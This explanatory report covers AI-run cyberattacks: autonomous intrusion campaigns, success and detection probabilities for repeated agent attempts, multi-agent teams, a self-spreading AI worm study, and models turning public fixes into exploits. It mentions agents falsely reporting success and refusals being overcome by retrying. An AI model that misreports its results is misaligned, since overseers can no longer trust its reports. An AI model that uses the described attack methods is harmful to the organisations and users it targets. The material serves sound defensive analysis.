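In September, Google had seen no attackers running fully autonomous systems that discover and exploit zero-days, CyberInsider reports. Google's November finding is consistent with that, because exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have a fix, which is easier because the fix shows where to look. The Hugging Face agents had found unknown flaws without human direction in July, but no attacker was running them.

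### Speed, breadth and noise

Much of the speed of these attacks comes from the AI not having to wait for people. Claude made several requests per second at its busiest in the 2025 campaign, and it could resume work after a break of days without anyone reconstructing what it had done. The operators also worked on several targets at once, because each target needed only minutes of their attention at a time.

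Most of the techniques were familiar. The 2025 group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Markovic quotes Google saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as typical ways in. The Hugging Face intrusion is the main exception because it used zero-days, but its agents also began with passwords and keys that people had left in public. Ordinary precautions would therefore have made several of these attacks harder.

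The agents also left many traces. Google says that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch, but it expects later tools to be stealthier. Traces help defenders only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert in June. Some agent traffic is also hard to spot. In the six-hour operation, it came from a legitimate organisation's addresses.

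The known cases may make AI-run attacks look noisier and clumsier than they are. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign by monitoring its own service, and Google found exploit_agent because the attackers left a server exposed. A careful operator with a private model would have avoided both mistakes.

Almost all the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in how the public sees it. Anthropic sells Claude to security teams, and argues in its report that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure from its own records. Google sells security services through Mandiant, and most public information about the six-hour theft and exploit_agent comes from Google.

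The Hugging Face case has the strongest support. OpenAI had reason to play down its responsibility and some reason to stress how capable its models were. But the victim published its own report before it knew who the attacker was, and when the two companies compared their findings, both had found the same stolen credentials and outside account. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

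## What does an attacker gain by running many agents at once?

An operator who can run one agent can usually run a hundred, limited mainly by money and computing power. The copies can attack one target repeatedly, attack many targets at once, or divide the work of a single attack. Repetition helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. Each attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

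### Repeated attempts on one target

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a hundred copies of one model share the same training and usually the same instructions and tools. If the model cannot exploit the only flaw on a server, the hundredth copy will probably get stuck where the first one did.

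A two-part model allows for this. Let q be the probability that the target has a weakness this AI can find and use. If it has one, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and if it has none, every attempt fails. The chance of at least one success is then:

q(1 − (1 − s)^n)

This cannot exceed q, however many attempts the attacker makes. The table compares the two formulas for q = 0.3 and s = 0.1. All its figures are illustrative.

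| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent at 3% | Chance of success if q = 0.3 and s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 12% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| 100 | 95% | 30% |

A single attempt has the same chance of success in both columns, so testing each target once cannot distinguish between them. That requires repeating the same attack on the same target many times, which researchers rarely do. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four older models 100 runs each against a server with three deliberately weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, and a small open-weight Qwen model did so in 25. Retrying would therefore help with either model. Even at 25% per run, ten independent runs would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

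However, many runs of the same model failed for the same reason. The Qwen model marked the job as finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 39 runs because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An attacker who runs every copy through one provider can lose many of them at once when that provider is overloaded.

Running more copies of a model does little when the task is beyond that model. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models the fix for each of 41 Chrome flaws. Eight publicly available models managed to run code of their own choosing on only one flaw, in any of the three set-ups tested. Mythos Preview did so on 18. An attacker facing one of the other flaws would have gained more from a better model than from a hundred more copies of a weaker one.

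In practice the ceiling is less sharp than the two-part model implies, because some weaknesses are within the AI's reach but very hard to find. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all the problems improved much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success per attempt. If an AI would find a weakness once in ten thousand attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a very well-funded attacker could run enough attempts that they might find it. So q depends partly on the attacker's budget.

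Attackers can also raise q by making the attempts less alike, for example by using several models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach that Anthropic used when searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. Anthropic told each copy to concentrate on a different file, so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

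One attempt can also build on another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using a different model's progress on the same target. A defender who only partly cleans up after a failed attack may therefore make the next one easier.

### Which defences reduce which number

Defenders can lower q by removing weaknesses, for example by fixing flaws, switching off old systems, or requiring a physical security key so that a stolen password is useless by itself. If a defender halves q in the example to 0.15, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds falls from 30% to 15%, and no number of further attempts makes up the difference.

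Defences that make each attempt harder lower s. One example is a honeypot, a decoy system that imitates a real one. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an attacker may spend much of its limited budget on honeypots. The effect varies because an agent can also recognise a decoy and move on.

Halving s to 0.05 reduces the chance of success after twenty attempts from 26% to 19%. After a hundred attempts, the chance is just under 30% either way. Friction therefore works best against an attacker who can make only a few attempts, or when combined with a limit on attempts, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords.

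The same defensive measure can affect either q or s, depending on the target's other flaws. Fixing a server's only exploitable flaw lowers q. If the server has a second flaw that is harder to exploit, fixing the easier one mainly lowers s.

### How success grows with computing budget

An attacker can spend a larger budget on more attempts or on longer ones. Longer attempts used to help little, because models lost track of the task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that by November 2025 recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

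In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10, which most criminals can afford. But each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last.

AISI and Irregular also measured the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell and then rose as the budget per attempt grew. Beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it cannot solve. If the cause was a mistake that a fresh copy might avoid, an attacker would do better to start again.

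Fresh attempts help an attacker most when a model succeeds only some of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports ten attempts per model at The Last Ones, the 32-step practice attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times and GPT-5.5 three times. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, five independent attempts would complete the attack at least once 83% of the time. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for GPT-5.5, which has completed every step, than for GLM-5.2, which stalled around step 11. If GLM-5.2 lacks a skill needed there, more copies will stall too.

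Results from a few attempts can mislead a defender. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading AI systems on realistic practice networks and found that results varied widely from run to run. If a company hires testers to attack it once with an AI agent and the agent fails, the company has learned little about whether any of twenty attempts would succeed.

Repetition also helps an attacker get past refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but the testers overcame this by retrying the task a few times.

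### Many targets at once

An attacker who does not care which organisation it breaks into will usually get more victims by spreading its attempts across many targets. In the illustrative example, a hundred attempts on one target produce 0.3 victims on average, while one attempt on each of a hundred similar targets produces three. A criminal looking for any company that will pay a ransom can spread its attempts this way, but a spy agency that wants the files of one particular ministry cannot.

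The average does not show the risk that defenders face because targets often share software. If a hundred companies run the same program and one agent learns to exploit a flaw in it, the other agents can reuse the method. Their chance of success then rises towards certainty at every company that has not fixed the flaw. exploit_agent worked this way, turning one published fix into attacks on many websites.

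*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI could spread through a varied network by itself. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so fixing the flaws they exploited stopped them. The worm in this study used a small open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for a week each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines.

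Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine worked. Most of the failures came from badly written attack code, not from choosing the wrong flaw. But the copies kept retrying, and each could take a different approach. They also stored passwords found on one machine and tried them on others. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and started new copies of itself on 20.4.

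The worm's spread slowed as it ran out of easy machines. If every attempt on every machine had a 44% chance of success, five independent attempts on each would have compromised about 94% of them. Instead, failures accumulated on the difficult machines, which is consistent with some targets being largely beyond the AI's ability. Some attempts may also have made later ones harder, because an earlier copy of the worm seems to have left the service it attacked broken or unresponsive.

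Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on the machines it took over, so that each new victim would cost the attacker nothing extra. The main experiments simulated this with a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model and a working copy of itself on a suitable machine in 69% of attempts. A real network would be harder to take over than the simulated one, where every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

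### Dividing the work

An attacker can also give different agents different jobs. T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, describe systems in which a supervisor assigns specialised agents to scout, find flaws and exploit them, and another agent checks the results. Each agent has less to keep track of, but the agents have to pass information to each other, so an error or a planted falsehood can spread through the whole group.

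The evidence that specialisation helps is mixed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source harnesses for automated hacking, all running the same DeepSeek model. Three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two ordinary coding agents with simple instructions also beat most of the specialised harnesses. On hard tasks, dividing the work could save tokens, because each agent read only what it needed.

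*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) is more favourable to teams. On 30 web hacking challenges, single agents often took steps that looked sensible individually but followed no overall plan. Multi-agent systems, especially those with a planner, solved the challenges more systematically. Both studies used self-contained challenges, so they do not show how much specialisation would help in an intrusion lasting days.

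Teams can also help without fixed roles. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using up to a hundred agents on 12 long tasks, including exploiting flaws in a browser. Most of the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours. Fifty agents working alone achieved at least 81% of the improvement that a hundred did. In other runs, agents worked in teams of ten and posted notes on a shared forum. The best of ten such teams beat the best of a hundred lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

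Larger teams did not always do better. On the four tasks where the researchers tried it, a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and worse than the best of ten teams of ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between quality and variety. Sharing discoveries raises a team's average result, but large groups tend to settle on a single approach, and several separate teams have more chances of an unusually good result than one large team. Adding a manager to assign the work also made teams of ten do worse.

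On the browser task, a lone agent reached an average of 3.75 of the 16 stages towards full control, while a team of ten averaged 5.40, only about a third of the way. The best of ten teams scored 17% higher than the best of a hundred lone agents. Teamwork somewhat raised the limit on what agents could achieve but came nowhere near removing it. The other 11 tasks did not involve hacking.

These experiments also had software that scored every attempt, so picking the best result was easy. An attacker can often check results too, for example by trying a stolen password. But eight of the 13 harnesses that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false success at least once. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had to check Claude's claims for the same reason, and a hundred agents would give them more claims to check.

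### Attempts and alarms

More attempts also trigger more alarms. If the defender has an independent 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance of at least one detection is 64% over twenty attempts and 99% over a hundred. The 5% figure is illustrative. In the example with q = 0.3, the attacker has nothing to find in 70% of cases, and in those cases a hundred attempts produce only alarms.

Detection prevents a break-in only if the defender responds before the first success. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attack can work at all (q = 0.3) and, if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of success (s = 0.1). The attacker makes up to a hundred attempts one after another, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. If the defender shuts the attacker out at the first alarm, in time to stop even the attempt that triggered it, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 30% to about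 20%. If the defender detects 30% of attempts, it falls to about 6%. But if the attacker launches all hundred attempts at once, each takes an hour, and the defender needs two hours to respond, the chance stays at 30%, because the defender will almost certainly detect the attack but too late to prevent the break-in.

Alarms can fail together, just as attempts can. If the defender's software does not recognise the attacker's technique, it may miss all hundred attempts. Suppose it has a 50% chance of recognising the technique and, if it does, catches 10% of attempts. The average is still 5% per attempt, but the chance of at least one detection in a hundred attempts is only about 50%, compared with 99% if detections were independent. Defenders therefore gain from having different kinds of alarm, for much the same reason that attackers gain from using different models.

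Spreading the attempts over many targets makes the alarms easier to overlook. One attempt on each of a hundred companies would trigger about five alarms, each at a different company. Unless those five companies shared information, each would think it had seen an isolated failed attack.

Few tests measure this trade-off. Most tests of attack success, including AISI's practice networks, ignore alarms, so they show only what a larger budget achieves when nobody responds. *ZERO-APT* (2026) is an exception. It set an AI attacker against a simulated defender at three levels of intensity. The defender's detection rate rose from 3.3% at the lowest level to 49.1% at the highest, and the attacker's success rate fell at each step. False alarms also fell, so the defender was not simply blocking everything. In one scenario, however, the attacker used each block to rule out one route and try another. A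 defender who blocks single actions but leaves the intruder connected may therefore help it narrow its search.

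## Can flaws be fixed before hostile AI exploits them?

Defenders can often fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, but they now have days or hours to do so instead of weeks. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can turn that information into an attack before most users have installed the fix. Attackers have little time to exploit a flaw in software that updates itself every week, but they have weeks or months to exploit one in many routers and medical devices.

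### From discovery to installation

A flaw normally goes through five stages before users are safe from it:

1. Someone discovers it.
2. The discoverer reports it privately to the software's maker.
3. The maker's programmers write a fix.
4. The maker releases a new version that contains the fix.
5. Users install the new version.

The patch gap is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users have it installed. If the software's code is public, the gap can begin at stage 3.

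People who report flaws usually give the maker up to 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says one assumption behind this practice is that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds. If many people run similar models over the same code, some of them will probably find the same flaws.

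Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker needs both a flaw and a working exploit for it. AI speeds up the search for both. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google found it and alerted the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. AI has also rapidly improved at writing exploits. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

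AI has done less to speed up installing fixes. Companies often test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A fix changes the code where the flaw was, so an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, as exploit_agent did. If a new version of a program rejects names longer than 64 characters, the old version probably mishandles them.

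With open-source software, outsiders can often read a fix before the maker releases it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its security fixes before release but describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker therefore has to recognise which changes matter. With closed software such as Windows, the attacker has to wait for the release and then compare the old and new compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code.

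This comparison used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Attackers now tend to move faster. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). In two extreme cases reported by Digital Today, attackers exploited a flaw in the Langflow programming tool 20 hours after disclosure and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than ten hours.

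Attackers use AI for this work, though not all of this speed comes from AI. Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for those flaws.

### How quickly models exploit a published fix

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how quickly Anthropic's models could exploit N-days, which are flaws that the maker has disclosed and fixed but that remain on machines without the fix. The researchers used 18 security fixes that Mozilla released in February and March 2026 for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The fixes appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before their release.

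Each model received the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's programmers had written for the fix, which could have shown how to trigger the flaw.

The first task was to write a file that crashed the old engine but not the new one, proving that the model had found the right flaw. The second was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine could not normally read. Models had three attempts at each.

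Claude Opus 4.5 produced a crash for 2 of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview's first crash took about 12 minutes. It then built eight different exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. At the pace Mandiant recorded in 2020, a 19-day gap would have closed before most attackers had an exploit, but an attacker who has one after an hour can use it for nearly all 19 days.

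The test left out some of an attacker's work. The researchers told the models which fixes to study, but an attacker would have to pick them out from many ordinary changes. The models also attacked the engine alone, without the further protections of the full browser. Anthropic acknowledged that these protections would have stopped some earlier exploits Claude wrote for Firefox.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws being fixed let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The models had the compiled programs, a software-generated reconstruction of the source code and Microsoft's brief public notes, but not the source code itself. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and built eight complete exploits. The eight exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. No other model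 completed one, so the lack of source code made the task harder.

Even a well-run company would have been too slow to install these fixes. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Companies that install urgent fixes first may also choose the wrong ones, because Microsoft's exploitability ratings reflect what human attackers can do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those, and a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely".

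### The same work with an open-weight model

Few attackers could have used Mythos Preview. In October 2026 Epoch AI tried a similar task with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the public information available on the day that version of Firefox came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version. The model had to work out which of these were security fixes and choose which to exploit. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

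GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any provider refused it.

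To exploit the most recent versions, the model needed both a published fix and a flaw that nobody had reported. KIberblick says the model found the same unreported flaw in every attempt. Other people running GLM-5.3 could presumably have found it too, which supports Anand's doubts about the 90-day practice. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

The same approach failed against Google Chrome, despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. An attacker would also have to bring victims to the malicious page. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) uses the Firefox result to argue that finding an exploit is only one step in causing harm.

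Both browsers now release updates every week. If fixes appear evenly through the week and each goes into the next release, the average wait is three and a half days. GLM-5.3 had at most 48 hours per attempt, which is less than the average wait, so weekly releases shorten the period of exposure but do not eliminate it. Some users will also stay exposed for longer because they delay restarting their browsers.

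Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This makes it harder for outside programmers to review a change, but attackers cannot start studying the fix until it is released, as with Windows. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

### Finding the flaws first

Software makers can use the same models before attackers do, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by 22 May 2026. That total counts only discoveries. Each flaw still had to go through the remaining stages before users were any safer, and the article's title suggests that repairs were not keeping up.

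Mozilla's work with the older Opus 4.6 first led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate.

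These repairs took a lot of work. Mozilla treated even the earlier batch of more than 100 bugs found by Opus 4.6 like an emergency and brought in several engineering teams, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The teams had to confirm that each bug was real before fixing it. Installing the fixes was easier, because Firefox downloads updates in the background and the user only has to restart it.

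Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a number of the 271 flaws would help only an attacker who had already used another flaw to take over the isolated process that displays web pages. Fixing them still matters, because attackers combine flaws in this way to take over a computer.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". They had not found them all by October, when GLM-5.3 found the unreported flaw, though it may have been in code that Mozilla wrote after April. A program that stays the same has a finite number of flaws, but each browser release adds code that may contain new flaws, so Mozilla will have to keep searching.

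### More disclosures and the October surge

The number of flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports these figures from Google's Threat Intelligence Group. More disclosures mean more repairs, but they also give attackers more fixes to study.

Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to 18. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". For example, Google saw one group of attackers using a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. A security company's AI agent had found the flaw, but attackers still reached some customers before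 the fix did.

Attackers exploit a tiny share of published flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws in 2026 by late September. A company that cannot install every fix at once can therefore start with the flaws attackers are known to use, which CISA lists in a public catalogue, and with systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

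So many serious flaws came out in October that some people called it "Black October". The most alarming were two in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Together, the two flaws, called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that the flaws were about a decade old, and that the security company Wiz, which helped disclose them, said AI had made it much easier to turn them into a working exploit.

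The people who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep them secret until the fixes were ready, but the information leaked, as Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) recounts. Events then moved quickly:

- On 17 October security companies recorded the first attempts to use the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- On 21 October PHP released the fixes. Exploit code was already circulating, and widespread attempts began soon afterwards.
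- On 24 October a researcher reported that attackers had successfully run commands on decoy servers.
- On 26 October CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave the federal agencies affected until 29 October to act.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were widespread, but there was much less evidence that they succeeded. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that researchers had seen no mass break-ins by 27 October. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an intrusion at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim after failing to confirm how the attackers got in. Six days is too short to judge the damage, since some intruders stay hidden for longer.

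The case also shows why installing a fix can be hard. Updating WordPress, a popular program for running websites, did not fix the PHP underneath it. Cisco and Oracle had built PHP into some of their own products, so their customers needed fixes from those companies as well. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that large organisations were installing the fixes immediately, and that small and medium businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

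PHP's maintainers left a third, related flaw for a routine release instead of issuing an emergency fix, because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). This is a reasonable way to prioritize with limited staff, provided that AI does not make the unlikely attack practical.

Lambert thinks the new models have so far caused trouble mainly for organisations that run large digital products, not for public infrastructure. He expects a costly change in how the industry maintains software, but is less confident of this than he was before October.

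### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders who fix flaws one at a time must race attackers after every disclosure. They can avoid some of these races by making a whole kind of flaw impossible.

Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. An attacker can use such an error to steal data or run commands. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of them, partly by rejecting unsafe code before it runs and partly by checking code as it runs. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages and using protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. For instance, a hardware shadow stack keeps a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to, so the processor can detect when an attacker has changed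 the ordinary copy.

Memory safety does not help against mistakes in a program's logic. The zero-day that Google reported in May worked because a developer had added an exception that skipped the second login check. The same mistake would have been possible in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Google says that AI models are particularly good at finding such mistakes, which traditional testing tools often miss because nothing crashes. As more software becomes memory-safe, attackers will probably concentrate on logic mistakes.

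Deleting code that nobody needs removes every flaw in it. Old features are good candidates, because few people look at them and attackers can still reach them. Switching a feature off has much the same effect, as long as an intruder cannot switch it back on. But even the most obscure features of a large program usually have a few users who depend on them.

A machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance because it can cover every input, while testing can cover only some. Someone states precisely what a program must never do, such as write outside its own memory, and then writes a proof that it cannot. A small, separate program checks each step and rejects a faulty proof, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

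Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. An attacking AI cannot find a flaw that a correct proof rules out, however many times it tries.

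But a proof covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. One of the 123, about a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. It also would not stop a program from sending private data to the wrong person, because that can happen without a memory error. Programmers have to prove the code again when they change it, and a proof about a library does not protect a company if an attacker gets an administrator's password.

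### Old devices and unpaid maintainers

None of this helps much with equipment that its owner cannot easily update. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Some can be updated only during scheduled maintenance, some depend on the manufacturer for every change, and some must run without interruption. KIberblick reports that Epoch is particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Web servers can have the same problem. According to Digital Matters, sites that run PHP 8.1 or older were the hardest to protect from PHP2Shell.

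A cheap exploit is especially useful against systems that no longer receive updates, because it keeps working. An attacker who spends $2,000 on an exploit for an up-to-date laptop may have a week or two to use it. A $2,000 exploit for a router whose maker has stopped issuing updates works until the owner replaces the device. Owners can replace such equipment, disconnect it or put another device in front of it to filter out known attacks. Filtering is the weakest of these options because an AI can try many variations of an attack.

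Small open-source projects have a different problem. Large companies may depend on their code, but a few volunteers may maintain it in their spare time. AI can produce more reports in a week than those volunteers could check in a year, and each report may be a real flaw, a duplicate or a mistake. SC Media reports that, under its disclosure policy, Anthropic has people review its reports, labels those that come from AI, and gets the maintainer's agreement before sending a project large numbers of them. The policy normally allows 90 days for a fix, or seven if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, but a hostile operator who finds the same flaw can exploit it during that time.

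Maintainers can also use AI to write the fixes. Google has CodeMender for this, and Anthropic is developing agents that write and test fixes. This saves the most work when the report arrives with a tested fix, though someone who knows the project still has to decide whether the change is right. Volunteers have little time to spare once they publish a fix. KIberblick describes a maintainer of the OCaml programming language whose proposed security fix prompted a scan within ten minutes.

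Organisations might eventually fix flaws without waiting for the software's maker. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that companies could use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products. This could help with abandoned software if the device accepts changes from its owner. But an organisation that alters a supplier's product has to test the changed version itself, and may have to repeat the repair after every official update.

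## Which barriers hold whatever the attacking AI is willing to do?

A hard barrier makes an action impossible without a particular secret, permission or flaw to exploit, so it holds even against an AI that never refuses. Friction only makes an action slow, tedious or expensive. AI agents overcome friction first because they can repeat steps with little effort.

### Hard barriers and friction

A company that moves its login page to an unlisted address slows attackers down, but anyone who tries enough addresses will find the page. If the page also requires a key stored on a physical device, finding the page is not enough to get in.

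When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues warned that protections relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries". They had seen the model write exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* likewise tells companies that they can no longer count on attacks being too tedious to attempt.

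Friction deters human attackers because their time is scarce. A specialist who expects to spend a month reaching a small firm's files will usually choose an easier victim. An AI agent's operator, however, pays mainly for computing. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in half a day, for under $1,000.

A secret code can be friction or a hard barrier, depending on what share of its possible values an attacker can try. A fixed six-digit code has a million possible values, and an agent that tries ten a second will get through them all in about 28 hours. If the account locks after ten wrong attempts, the agent's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 100,000, however long it is willing to keep trying. But an attacker who makes ten guesses on each of 10,000 such accounts has almost a 10% chance of getting into at least one. A random 128-bit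 key doesn't need a lock, because trying every value at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years.

### What stopped Mythos Preview on Linux

In Anthropic's tests on the Linux kernel, which many servers run, layered barriers stopped some attacks but not others. Mythos Preview found several memory errors there, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of these into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered protections.

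Mythos Preview did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it gained full control by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. One protection it had to overcome places the kernel's code and data at random locations in memory, so attackers who can overwrite memory do not know what they are overwriting. Carlini and colleagues count this as a hard barrier, but the model got past it by using another flaw to read the locations. This kind of hard barrier forces the attacker to find one more flaw, which AI has become good at doing.

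In these tests, the boundary between machines held better than the boundary between accounts on one machine, so a company would do well to keep its most sensitive data on a separate machine, not just under a separate account. The tests don't show how much each protection contributed, because Anthropic did not report the same attacks with protections switched off.

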